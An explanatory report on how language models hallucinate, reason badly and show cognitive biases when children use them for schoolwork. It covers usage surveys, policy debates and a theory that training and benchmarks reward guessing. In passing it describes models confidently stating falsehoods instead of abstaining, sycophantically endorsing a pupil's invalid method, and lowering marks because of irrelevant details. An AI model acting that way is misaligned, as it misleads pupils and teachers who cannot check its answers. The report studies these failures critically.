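# Hallucination, Reasoning Errors and Cognitive Biases in Language Models Used for Children's Education

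## How language models fail and how their output reaches pupils

A large language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, children have begun using these products for homework, teachers have used them to draft lessons and quizzes, and software companies have built tutoring programs on them. Much of the models' output is correct and useful, but some is false, badly reasoned or skewed by irrelevant details, and a child still learning the subject may have no way to tell.

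An invented example shows what can go wrong. The task, meant for ten-year-olds, is to simplify the fraction 16/64. The answer is 1/4, because 16 goes into 16 once and into 64 four times.

Suppose a pupil asks a language model for help. The model gives the right answer but also hallucinates, adding that the word "fraction" comes from Fractus, a Roman mathematician who worked out how to share bread equally. No such mathematician existed, and the word comes from the Latin for breaking.

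Suppose instead that the model tells the pupil to simplify 16/64 by crossing out the 6s, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. Crossing out the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. The model has made a reasoning error, and a pupil who checks only the final answer will repeat it in the next exercise.

Later a teacher pastes in the pupil's own explanation, which is good, and asks for a mark out of ten, mentioning that the child got 3 in last week's spelling test. The model gives it 5, but would have given it 9 without the spelling score. This is a cognitive bias because an irrelevant number lowered the mark.

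### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the text so far (the pupil's question, any instructions from the company behind the product, and the reply up to that point) and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred of these rounds. Most current models use the transformer design, which weights parts of the earlier text differently in each round, so the "64" in the question can still strongly influence the answer.

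The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, developers run the model over a very large body of text, including textbooks, essays, forums and academic websites, and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. In the second, they train it to answer questions, using examples of good replies and ratings of replies. Many products can now also search the web, run a calculation or generate pages of working before they reply, which helps, but the model still produces the pupil's answer one token at a time.

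Nothing in that loop, on its own, checks whether a sentence is true. A model learns grammar, a confident tone and the general shape of an explanation thoroughly because they recur across millions of documents, but a particular fact may appear in only a handful or in none. The sentence about Fractus is therefore as fluent as one about Latin would have been. Training adds to the problem because it tends to reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Children are used to teachers who slow down or say "I think" when they are unsure. A model's prose often lacks these cues, and when they do appear, they may not reflect how likely the statement is to be true.

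*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies of language models in education, describes the resulting danger as students "mistaking linguistic fluency for epistemic reliability". It also likens the models to parrots that repeat forms of language without understanding them. That claim is much more contested, and the warning does not depend on it, because a model could understand fractions very well and still produce a false sentence in the same even tone as a true one.

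### Telling the failures apart

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" covers. Delikoura and colleagues apply it to any output that is factually wrong or based on a misreading of the request's context. They list four kinds: errors from gaps in the model's internal knowledge, errors from a misread prompt or image, several facts fused into one wrong claim, and direct contradictions of established facts. In 2023, OpenAI used the word for both invented facts and logical mistakes. Some researchers report a "hallucination rate" that is the share of answers a model got wrong.

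*Where LLMs Fail* (Choi and Smith, 2026), an overview for the Learning Agency, an education organisation in Washington, defines hallucination more narrowly, as false, fabricated or unsupported information that the model presents with confidence. From here on, this report uses the word in this narrower sense, to mean a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, if a teacher supplies a passage and asks for quiz questions on it, a claim that appears nowhere in the passage is unsupported, so it counts as a hallucination even if it is true. A study that counts every wrong answer as a hallucination measures something wider, and its figures are not directly comparable with those of a study that counts only invented facts.

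A reasoning error is an invalid step in a solution, explanation or judgement, whether or not the conclusion is right. It can occur without any false claim about the world. A reader can find a hallucination by looking up the claim, but finding a reasoning error means checking that each step follows from the ones before it, which takes some understanding of the subject.

Cognitive bias is a systematic departure from sound judgement. It is the hardest of these failures to see in a single reply, because a mark of 5 out of 10 doesn't look wrong on its own. The bias shows only when somebody resubmits the same work with an irrelevant detail changed and finds that the marks keep moving in the same direction. Psychologists coined the term for human judgement. Applied to a model, it describes a pattern in the output and implies nothing about whether the model has a mind.

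The failures also overlap. If the pupil writes "it's 1/4 because you cross out the 6s, right?" and the model agrees, it has endorsed an invalid step, probably because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or praise the user even when this makes the answer less accurate.

Social prejudice and unsafe content are separate problems from those above. Social prejudice is also called bias. Delikoura and colleagues cite research in which prompts with male-associated names drew more confident or positive assessments than equivalent prompts with female-associated names. Researchers test for it as they do for a cognitive bias, by changing one detail and comparing the results, but here the detail indicates a social group, and the harm is unfair treatment of that group. Unsafe content is material that is violent, sexual or otherwise harmful to a child. This has little to do with accuracy, since correct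 instructions for a dangerous experiment are unsafe and the false tale of Fractus is harmless.

### Three routes to the pupil

How much any of these failures matters depends partly on who sees the output before the child does.

In advance review, a person checks generated material before it is stored and shown to pupils. Lesson planning is an everyday example. Choi and Smith describe how Claude for Teachers, a version of Anthropic's model, retrieves content that matches curriculum standards when it drafts a lesson plan. Whether pupils get reviewed material depends on the teacher checking and correcting the questions before class, not on the product. Advance review gives the checker time, and one correction benefits every pupil who later uses the item, but the material cannot respond to what a particular child has just written.

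Under live supervision, the model drafts each message during the lesson, and a tutor approves, edits or replaces it before the pupil sees it. Tutors on Eedi, a British maths platform, worked this way in a 2025 trial in secondary schools, with drafts from LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. Pupils get replies to their own mistakes, and the tutor has to judge each draft while the pupil waits.

In direct use, the pupil receives the model's output before any person has checked it. Examples include a child typing a homework question into ChatGPT or working with Khanmigo, a tutoring program from the non-profit Khan Academy. The use is still direct if software screens the reply first, often with a second model, or if a teacher reads the conversation afterwards.

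Surveys of children mostly capture direct use, because they ask children what they use themselves. A pupil may never realise that a quiz their teacher generated and checked was made with AI. When children choose a tool themselves, they seldom choose one built for school. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which studies children and media, asked 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 which AI tool they used most often. ChatGPT came first with 40%, followed by Google's tools with 24%. Educational tools such as Khanmigo, together with schools' own systems, accounted for 4%.

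### How many children use them

The surveys differ in their respondents, dates and definitions of use. The American survey, from March 2026, included the AI summaries shown above search results, which a child can see without looking for them. Only children who used AI were asked about schoolwork. The table below therefore gives a rough figure for all children, calculated by multiplying the share who used AI by the share of those children who used it for schoolwork.

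EU Kids Online (2026), a research network, surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 European countries in 2025. It counted as users those who had used generative AI for at least one of eight purposes in the past month. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, covers Britain. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) covers internet users aged 12 to 17 in ten countries, including Brazil, Jordan, Mexico and Pakistan. The research organisation RAND asked American secondary pupils only about homework, and the education news site K-12 Dive reported the results.

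| Survey | What it counts | Share of children, by age |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, US, March 2026 | Ever used AI for schoolwork (calculated) | 9–12: about 60%; 13–15: about 81%; 16–17: about 86% |
| RAND, in K-12 Dive, US, December 2025 | Uses AI for homework | Middle school: 46%; high school: 63% |
| EU Kids Online, 17 countries, 2025 | Any generative AI in the past month | 9–10: 45%; 11–12: 62%; 13–14: 78%; 15–16: 86% |
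| Ofcom, UK, published May 2026 | Uses AI | 8–17: 56%; 16–17: 66% |
| UNICEF Innocenti, ten countries, to early 2025 | Ever used AI | 12–14: 33%; 15–17: 44% |

AI use rises with age wherever the surveys allow a comparison, and most teenagers in the richer countries now use it. The figures for the youngest children are less reliable. In four of the European countries, fewer than fifty children aged 9 or 10 took part, and national results for that age range from 9% in Ireland to 100% in the Czech Republic. The Czech figure is 100% for every age group, which seems more likely to reflect a problem with the data than actual use. For schoolwork, a third of the European children had used AI in the past month to write essays or stories, and 35% had used it to summarise or explain a longer text.

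All these figures go out of date quickly. RAND's figure for middle schoolers rose from 30% in May 2025 to 46% by December. The UNICEF surveys ended before that rise, so they probably understate present use, though even then an estimated 13 million children in the ten countries had used AI for homework. The figures also depend on how the survey questions are worded. *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025 that put the share of American teenagers doing so at 54%. By August 2026, *Is AI Helping Kids Think or Thinking for Them?* (Murphy, 2026) gave a figure of seven in ten from another national survey. Of those who used AI for schoolwork, about six in ten had used it to get an answer directly.

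### Why a learner is not an expert user

A maths teacher who saw the crossed-out sixes would reject the method at once and lose only a few seconds. People who already know a field can benefit from an unreliable assistant because checking a draft usually takes them less effort than writing one. The ten-year-old asked because they do not know how to simplify a fraction, and they cannot recognise the bad method without the understanding the lesson was meant to provide. Looking the answer up elsewhere does not help much either, since 1/4 is correct.

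Children also tend to overestimate what the software can do. Only 35% of those in the Common Sense Media survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones, and about half had heard from a school or teacher how to judge whether information from AI is accurate. Teenagers interviewed by EU Kids Online compared ChatGPT to having their own teacher. The more skilled among them checked its answers against other sources, and several switched to English because they found more mistakes in their own language. Younger children who know little English do not have that option.

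Among the American children who used AI, 55% of those who found maths hard to learn used it for schoolwork at least once a week, compared with 46% of those who found maths easier.

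## Four views on using fallible models with children

Teachers, companies and governments disagree about what to do when pupils cannot check a model's answers. Some want an expert to approve everything a child sees. Others think that, with automatic checks, models are now accurate enough for children to use directly, and that withholding a tutor from a child who needs one also does harm. A third group expects errors to remain whatever anyone does, and wants pupils to learn to doubt and check the answers. A fourth prefers textbooks and older tutoring software, and would keep chatbots away from younger pupils. Few people hold only one of these views, and some hold different views for children of different ages.

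### Expert approval

The case for expert approval is that a teacher knows more than the child who asked for help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the Eedi trial, in which tutors were asked to revise every draft until they would be satisfied sending it themselves. The paper justifies this by saying that models fabricate information and may erode critical thinking, risks it considers more serious in schools. Earlier, *GPT-3-driven pedagogical agents for training children's curious question-asking skills* (Abdelghani, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cited hallucination and cognitive bias as reasons for having human experts rate an early model's prompts for children.

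Approval also makes someone accountable. New York City lets teachers plan lessons with AI, but in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, schools chancellor Kamar Samuels holds them responsible for the accuracy of whatever they produce with it.

A human tutor working between the model and the pupil can do more than filter the model's output. Susannah Hardyman, who runs the British education charity Impetus, told Schools Week that AI could extend parts of tutoring when it works alongside people who keep pupils engaged and build trust. Some evidence suggests that this combination works. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a 2024 trial of Tutor CoPilot, which offers a human tutor three possible replies to choose from, edit or regenerate. Researchers randomly assigned 1,000 American elementary pupils to tutors with or without the tool. Pupils whose tutors had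 it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was nine points for pupils whose tutors had low ratings or little experience.

That result supports giving tutors a model. It is weaker evidence on whether the tutors are necessary, because no group of pupils received the model's suggestions directly. The pupils of weaker tutors also gained the most, and those tutors may be the least likely to recognise a bad suggestion.

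### Direct use with automatic checks

Advocates of direct use compare a model with the help a child would otherwise get, which is often none. Sal Khan writes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that he started Khan Academy because "access to a great education should not depend on where you live", on family income or on the luck of finding the right tutor. The gap in results is large in England, where 25.6% of disadvantaged pupils achieved a strong pass in English and maths at GCSE, the exams taken at about 16, in 2024–25, compared with 52.8% of other pupils. Schools Week reported those figures alongside a government plan to offer disadvantaged pupils AI tutoring, with tools in schools by the end of 2027.

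John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a related argument in *AI Tutors* (2024), his debate with Warner. He said that books and the internet gave people information they still had to interpret, whereas a model can apply something like expertise to a person's specific problem. In *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, Burns (2026) sees particular promise for these models in countries with severe teacher shortages but would keep teachers involved.

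This side's best figure on accuracy comes from the Eedi trial, where tutors found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts from a 2025 model. Craig Barton, Eedi's head of education, says in Eedi's *Five Things I Learned from Bibi Groot* that his own error rate as a classroom teacher was considerably higher. The model's true error count is probably a little higher than five, because the tutors searched for errors only among the drafts they had changed and would have missed any mistake they approved during the lesson.

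Barton thinks schools should worry about homework done by ChatGPT. Eedi's tutor, by contrast, starts only when a pupil gets a question wrong. It addresses only the misconception behind that answer, asks questions instead of giving solutions, and stops when the pupil understands or is making no progress. Bibi Groot, Eedi's behavioural scientist, describes a move from checking every message to letting the model run on its own and alerting a human moderator when a conversation goes off track.

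Khanmigo already works without a person approving each reply. Khan Academy uses a separate program to check the maths, and found across 1.04 million tutoring threads that skipping this check when a reply did not need it caused no loss of accuracy. Expert approval would be hard to supply on that scale. Spending ten seconds on one message in each thread would take a tutor nearly 2,900 hours.

Khan has since conceded that access alone does little. In an interview reprinted as WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he said of Khanmigo, "For a lot of students, it was a non-event", because they "just didn't use it much". This weakens the claim that withholding a chatbot harms pupils, since a tutor cannot help struggling pupils catch up if they ignore it. In December 2026, Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* reported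 a study that found AI tutors less effective than human teachers, with one tool struggling to give good feedback. This finding matters less to the argument from access, because an AI tutor that is worse than a teacher may still be better than no tutor.

### Teaching pupils to doubt and check

Reviewers and school-approved software have no control over a child's use of ChatGPT at home. Few children mainly use tools built for school, so even a perfect approval system in schools would leave most of what children read from models unchecked.

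Daisy Christodoulou, an education writer who works on assessment at No More Marking, comes close to this view in the organisation's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*. She was impressed by the Eedi trial but doubts that anyone will soon eliminate errors, so she wants "social norms around errors". When a human teacher makes a slip, two or three pupils look puzzled and raise their hands. Schools have had centuries to develop such habits, and she asks what a pupil who suspects a chatbot is wrong should do.

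To estimate roughly how much a class helps in catching mistakes, suppose each of thirty pupils has a 10% chance of spotting a given one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one pupil spots it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, compared with 10% for a pupil alone with a chatbot. The real advantage is smaller because classmates share misconceptions and some keep quiet, but a pupil tutored one-to-one has none of it.

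Errors can also be good teaching material. A teacher could write 16/64 on the board with the sixes crossed out and ask why the trick works here but fails for 12/24. To answer, pupils have to explain that simplifying a fraction means dividing the top and bottom by the same number, and that deleting a digit isn't division. They may well learn more from this than from another page of correct examples.

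However, the teacher has told the class to look for a mistake, whereas chatbot errors come without warning. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), Jo Anne Simon, a New York state assembly member and former teacher, described meeting teenagers who wanted to think critically and did not want AI to hand them answers. But she added that young people "don't necessarily know the difference". At the press conference, the city made lessons on AI compulsory in high school. Pupils will take two 45-minute modules a year, covering misinformation, overreliance, privacy, bias and how AI works, which leaves little time to practise spotting errors in each school subject.

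### Checked material, and no chatbots for younger pupils

Several governments have decided that younger children should not use these tools at school. New York City's moratorium, announced in September 2026 and lasting one school year, bars pupil-facing generative AI up to eighth grade, when pupils are about 14. It covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The city is also switching off the AI parts of more than 38 programs it had allowed. Los Angeles has adopted a moratorium too, according to *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Klein, 2026). *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (Solsvik, 2026) describes a similar rule for pupils aged 6 to 13.

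The people behind these rules worry more that AI will make learning too easy than that it will give false answers. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that AI makes young children more likely to skip important steps in learning to read, write and do mathematics. Samuels told the New York press conference that children learn by getting hard problems wrong and trying again: "That struggle isn't a flaw in the system — it is learning." Mayor Zohran Mamdani compared AI to a kitchen stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use but a sixteen-year-old can learn to use safely. These arguments would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. In *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson had petitioned for a longer pause with no age limit, which would also have stopped new contracts for products that use AI.

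Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils, apart from those sponsored by companies that stand to profit. The Tutor CoPilot trial found a benefit for elementary pupils, but its AI advised tutors rather than writing to children. There is less evidence on tools that pupils use directly. Two months after the announcement, *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reported a study suggesting that a little AI-powered maths practice might help struggling middle schoolers.

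Christodoulou makes a separate argument about accuracy. A textbook can come close to zero errors, especially by its second edition, because thousands of readers see the same page and any of them can report a mistake. The same is true of an intelligent tutoring system, an older kind of teaching software that gives step-by-step help from rules and hints written by people. A language model writes a new reply to each child, so no earlier reader has had a chance to report its mistakes.

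Older software also has a long record. Burns cites Kulik and Fletcher's 2016 review of 50 studies, which concluded that intelligent tutoring systems can match human tutoring. Recent results are more modest. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of Maths-Whizz in 63 English primary schools. The program adapts the level, pace and order of maths activities to each child. The Education Endowment Foundation, which commissioned the trial, reported one extra month's progress on average. Pupils used the program for 32 minutes a week, well below the recommended 45 to 60.

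Fixed material has a drawback too, because its writers cannot anticipate every question. Christodoulou compares pre-written hints to a customer-service menu where none of the options fits. In the Eedi trial, pupils who received such hints answered the first question of the next topic correctly 56% of the time, compared with 66% for pupils tutored by the supervised model.

### Combining the views

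New York's policy draws on three of the four views. Younger pupils get no chatbots, older ones learn about AI's flaws and may try a few approved programs under supervision, and staff can use a model to draft materials for any grade if they take responsibility for the result. Norway also divides pupils by age. It allows cautious, supervised use from ages 14 to 16 and wants students aged 17 to 19 to learn to use AI appropriately.

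Expert approval is compatible with a preference for fixed material. Once a teacher has checked a model's quiz and stored it, the quiz is as fixed as a textbook page, and the remaining disagreement is over who should write the first draft. In *DFE Backs AI Tutoring To Close The Attainment Gap*, Third Space Learning, which sells tutoring to British schools, advises them to look for AI tutors whose content was created by teachers rather than generated by AI. Such software can still respond to a pupil, but it produces less new text that could be wrong.

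The British government appears to combine direct use with a ban. Paul Waugh opposed the use of chatbots in schools in Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026), while the tutoring plan for disadvantaged pupils went ahead. The two are consistent only if a purpose-built tutor differs enough from a general chatbot, and both may run on similar models. Eedi's plan to alert a moderator is a compromise between direct use and expert approval. It offers less protection than approval because the pupil reads the message first, and a plausible wrong method may never raise an alert.

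Some conflicts are harder to settle. Requiring a tutor to approve every message limits tutoring to the number of tutors available, so it doesn't satisfy people whose main concern is children without a tutor. Teaching children to doubt chatbots can also undermine direct use. Christodoulou fears that a pupil who meets a dozen errors a year will stop believing the chatbot when it is right. A school that excludes chatbots until pupils are 14 has fewer chances to teach younger children how to check them, although many of those children already use AI for schoolwork.

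Supporters of fixed material also disagree about screens. Tutoring software needs one, but New York now allows no individual screen time up to second grade and recommends at most 30 minutes a day in grades three to five. Norway plans to fund more books in place of tablets.

### Counting lasting false beliefs

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few quantities, which a simple formula connects:

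Expected lasting false beliefs = N × e × (1 − r) × (1 − d) × h

The table defines each term and illustrates it with an invented example in which a model drafts 1,000 messages a year for each of 100 pupils. A stored quiz question seen by thirty pupils counts as thirty messages.

| Term | Meaning | Invented value | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Messages drafted for pupils | 100,000 | 100,000 messages |
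| e | Share of messages that contain an error | 1% | 1,000 errors |
| r | Share of errors caught before delivery | 80% | 200 errors reach pupils |
| d | Share of delivered errors that pupils notice | 25% | 150 go unnoticed |
| h | Share of unnoticed errors that leave a lasting false belief | 20% | 30 false beliefs |

Those who want expert approval rely on a high r. Supporters of direct use argue that e is already small and that software can supply much of r. Lessons in doubting and checking are meant to raise d. Keeping chatbots out of primary schools reduces N to zero during the school day, though not at home. The textbooks that replace them have a very low e.

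Because the terms multiply, a small improvement in a good check can matter more than it seems to. Raising r, the share of errors the check catches, from 80% to 90% halves the number of errors that reach pupils, just as halving the model's error rate would. Raising r from 10% to 20% cuts that number by only a ninth.

Christodoulou uses the Eedi trial's error rate of 0.14% to estimate N × e, the number of errors a pupil would see with nobody checking. She assumes 50 messages a lesson, five lessons a week and 35 weeks a year, or 8,750 messages. A pupil using the chatbot in every maths lesson would therefore see about 12 errors a year. How many of these would do lasting damage depends on d and h, which the trial could not measure because tutors had removed the errors they found.

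### Why the terms are not independent

Each share in the formula applies only to the errors left from the previous step. Multiplying r from a study of reviewers by d from a study of pupils usually gives too low a total, because children are likely to miss the same errors that reviewers miss.

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 errors in the example are obvious, such as a sum that plainly doesn't add up, and 500 are subtle, such as an invalid method that reaches the right answer. Reviewers catch 96% of the obvious errors and 64% of the subtle ones, or 80% overall. That leaves 20 obvious errors and 180 subtle ones. If pupils notice 70% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, they will spot 14 obvious errors and 36 subtle ones. That is 50 out of 200, or the 25% in the table.

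If a researcher showed the same pupils all 1,000 errors, the pupils would notice 450, or 45%. Putting 45% into the formula would give 22 lasting false beliefs, when the true figure is 30. Anyone who combines an automatic check with a human one risks the same underestimate, particularly if the checking model was trained on much the same text as the model that made the mistake. Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer also helps little when it makes the same mistake each time.

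The last term, h, also depends on the earlier ones, though the direction is less clear. An invalid method that gets past every check may become a habit because the pupil uses it again. The story of Fractus might get past the checks just as easily, but the pupil might forget it within days.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts errors that pupils believe but ignores correct statements that they reject. In the example, 99,000 messages contain no error. If lessons in scepticism led pupils to dismiss 1% of those, they would reject 990 correct messages while noticing 50 wrong ones. Some rejections are harmless because the pupil looks up the answer and finds that it was right. Others leave a child with a misconception that the tutor had tried to correct. Reviewers and automatic checks can also block good drafts, so the pupil waits or gets a blander reply. A fair test of any safeguard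 therefore has to measure how often it rejects correct material as well as how many errors it catches.

Nobody can yet reliably estimate the benefits of tutoring either, and they matter because a tutor that leaves thirty false beliefs but clears up three thousand may be well worth having. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that AI improved students' work while they had access to it, but results were mixed when they later worked alone. Stanford SCALE's November update, published under the same title (2026), drew on 52 causal studies, up from 20 in March, but only five of the new studies of pupil-facing AI took place in American schools. Results also vary with the tool and the learner. Barshay's article reporting the hopeful result for middle schoolers also described an AI assistant that lowered college students' engagement and grades.

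The formula also leaves out the harm that most worries Støre and Samuels, which occurs when a correct answer saves a child from thinking. It gives every false belief the same weight, although, unlike belief in an invented Roman figure, a wrong idea of what a fraction is will damage years of later maths.

Cognitive bias fits the formula least well. Suppose a model lowers a pupil's maths mark because of an irrelevant spelling score. Its feedback can be entirely true and leave the pupil with no mistaken belief about fractions, but they may still decide that they are bad at maths.

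## Why models state falsehoods, and how often

The share of messages that contain an error, e in the formula, varies widely with what a pupil asks. A model that always names the capital of France correctly may invent a birthday for a minor poet. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at OpenAI, gives the best-known explanation. It argues that the first stage of training makes some falsehoods unavoidable, and that later stages fail to remove them because developers compare models on tests that reward guessing. The same four authors published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

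### From judging statements to producing them

The argument starts from a task that looks easier than writing, which is to judge whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training text and half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can sit this test, because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as "judged valid" if that probability is above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which judges badly must also generate falsehoods, at roughly twice the rate:

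err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − V/E − δ

"iiv" stands for "is it valid". The table applies the formula to a model asked for people's birthdays. The 10% and 1% figures are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Birthday example |
|---|---|---|
| err | Probability that the model's answer is an error | To be found |
| err_iiv | Share of statements in the test that the model misjudges | 10% |
| V/E | Number of valid answers to a question, divided by the number of plausible wrong ones | 2/364, or about 0.5% (the right date and "I don't know", against 364 wrong dates) |
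| δ | Gap between the total probability the model gives to everything above the threshold and how often those statements really occur | 1% |

The model must therefore get at least 20% − 0.5% − 1%, or about 18%, of birthdays wrong.

The factor of two arises because falsehoods fill half of the test, so each one makes up only 1/(2E) of it. If the model rates a falsehood above the threshold of 1/E, it produces that falsehood with a probability more than twice its share of the test. The model may also rate some truths too low. If δ is small, the low-rated statements as a group must still come up about as often in the model's output as they do in the training text. Falsehoods far outnumber truths in that group, so most of its probability falls on them.

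Training keeps the calibration gap δ small, because a model with a large gap could predict the text better by scaling its probabilities up or down. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly and have a very large δ. The bound therefore applies to a model that has completed only the first stage of training. It gives no error rate for a finished product such as ChatGPT, whose later training can increase δ.

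### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to tell correct grammar and spelling from incorrect because they follow patterns, but birthdays don't follow any pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after the first stage of training is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts corrections that shrink as the training text grows. With 100 million examples and no calibration gap, they lower the 20% to about 18%.

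The proof builds on an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them were of species seen only once, about one in five further sightings should be of a new species. Facts that appear only once in the training text can be used in the same way to estimate how many are missing from it. A model asked for a missing fact can only guess or abstain.

Models are unlikely to make mistakes on much of what primary schools teach. Country capitals, for example, appear often in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Errors are more likely in local history, because a fact such as the name of the mill owner who founded a village school may appear in only one digitised newsletter.

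Some errors need a different explanation. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. Commonly repeated falsehoods are another exception. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory defined a fact as something found in the source documents. If a model learned from old textbooks that different parts of the tongue detect different tastes, it would repeat its sources accurately but still be wrong.

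### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

After the first stage of training, developers can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think developers do too little of this because of how they score models. Of the ten influential tests examined in the 2025 paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking guide could still rank an abstention below a helpful-looking answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose their data, their training methods and which model to release.

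Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and an abstention earns nothing, so over 100 such questions the guesser gains 20 points and states 80 falsehoods. Now let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can expect:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) On average, the 20% guess now loses 2.2 points, an answer with a 75% chance of being right scores zero, and one with a 90% chance gains 0.6.

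The scoring method can change which model ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues ran two smaller OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 3 and declining scored 0, GPT-5-mini would score about −46 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −210, so both would have scored higher by declining every question.

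In a second experiment, in February 2026, researchers tested a simple remedy on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice and compared the answers, keeping the first if they agreed and abstaining otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro's false answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A company that advertises accuracy therefore has a reason not to use this method. When the researchers stated the marking scheme in the question, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers they tried. They want the established tests to include such instructions, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

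### Objections to the account

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that rewards cannot fix hallucination because the transformer design causes it. On their view, a transformer continues patterns of words and has no representation of what it knows. It therefore does not stop when it lacks the facts, and it produces something plausible where its training text has little information. In their experiments, false answers stopped completely only when a separate program checked each claim against a structured store of facts and made the model abstain if the check failed.

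The strongest form of that claim doesn't fit the results above. A model can generate "I don't know" like any other string of tokens, and GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to abstain as one more pattern. Their objection to relying on this is stronger, because a learned habit of abstaining doesn't check answers against the facts and may fail on exactly the questions where a pupil needs it. But their checking program succeeded because it already held the relevant facts. A school could supply those for one course, but hardly for every question a child might ask.

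*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some hallucination is unavoidable and that the way published tests are scored makes it worse. It also says that the people who rate replies during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, a pressure that changing the tests would not remove. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of its paper, agrees that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. But it says hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

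Training experiments mostly support the view that rewards matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a moderate reward for abstaining and found significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Training that rewards only a final answer can have the opposite effect. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2025 that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in subjects the training covered. That average comes from two pairs of models.

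Commercial incentives may be harder to change than tests. Wei Xing, an academic, argues in The Conversation that users want a confident answer to any question and that estimating how certain an answer is takes extra computation. The February remedy took extra computation because every question needed two answers and a comparison. A homework app that answers "I don't know" more often than its rivals may also lose pupils to them, regardless of which is more truthful.

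### What AA-Omniscience measures

Some tests now penalise guessing. One is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Its main score, from −100 to 100, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". It counts only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and gives the share of them that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. This is easy to misread as meaning that 59% of all the model's answers were false. If a model with that rate gets 60 of 100 questions right, it gives false answers to about 24 of the other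 40.

Rates differ widely among the leading models. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon had the best net score, 54, which implies about 59 right answers and 5 false ones per 100 questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% right, but its net score of 46 implies about 22 false answers per 100. A school choosing by accuracy alone would therefore pick Fable, even though it states over four times as many falsehoods as Carbon.

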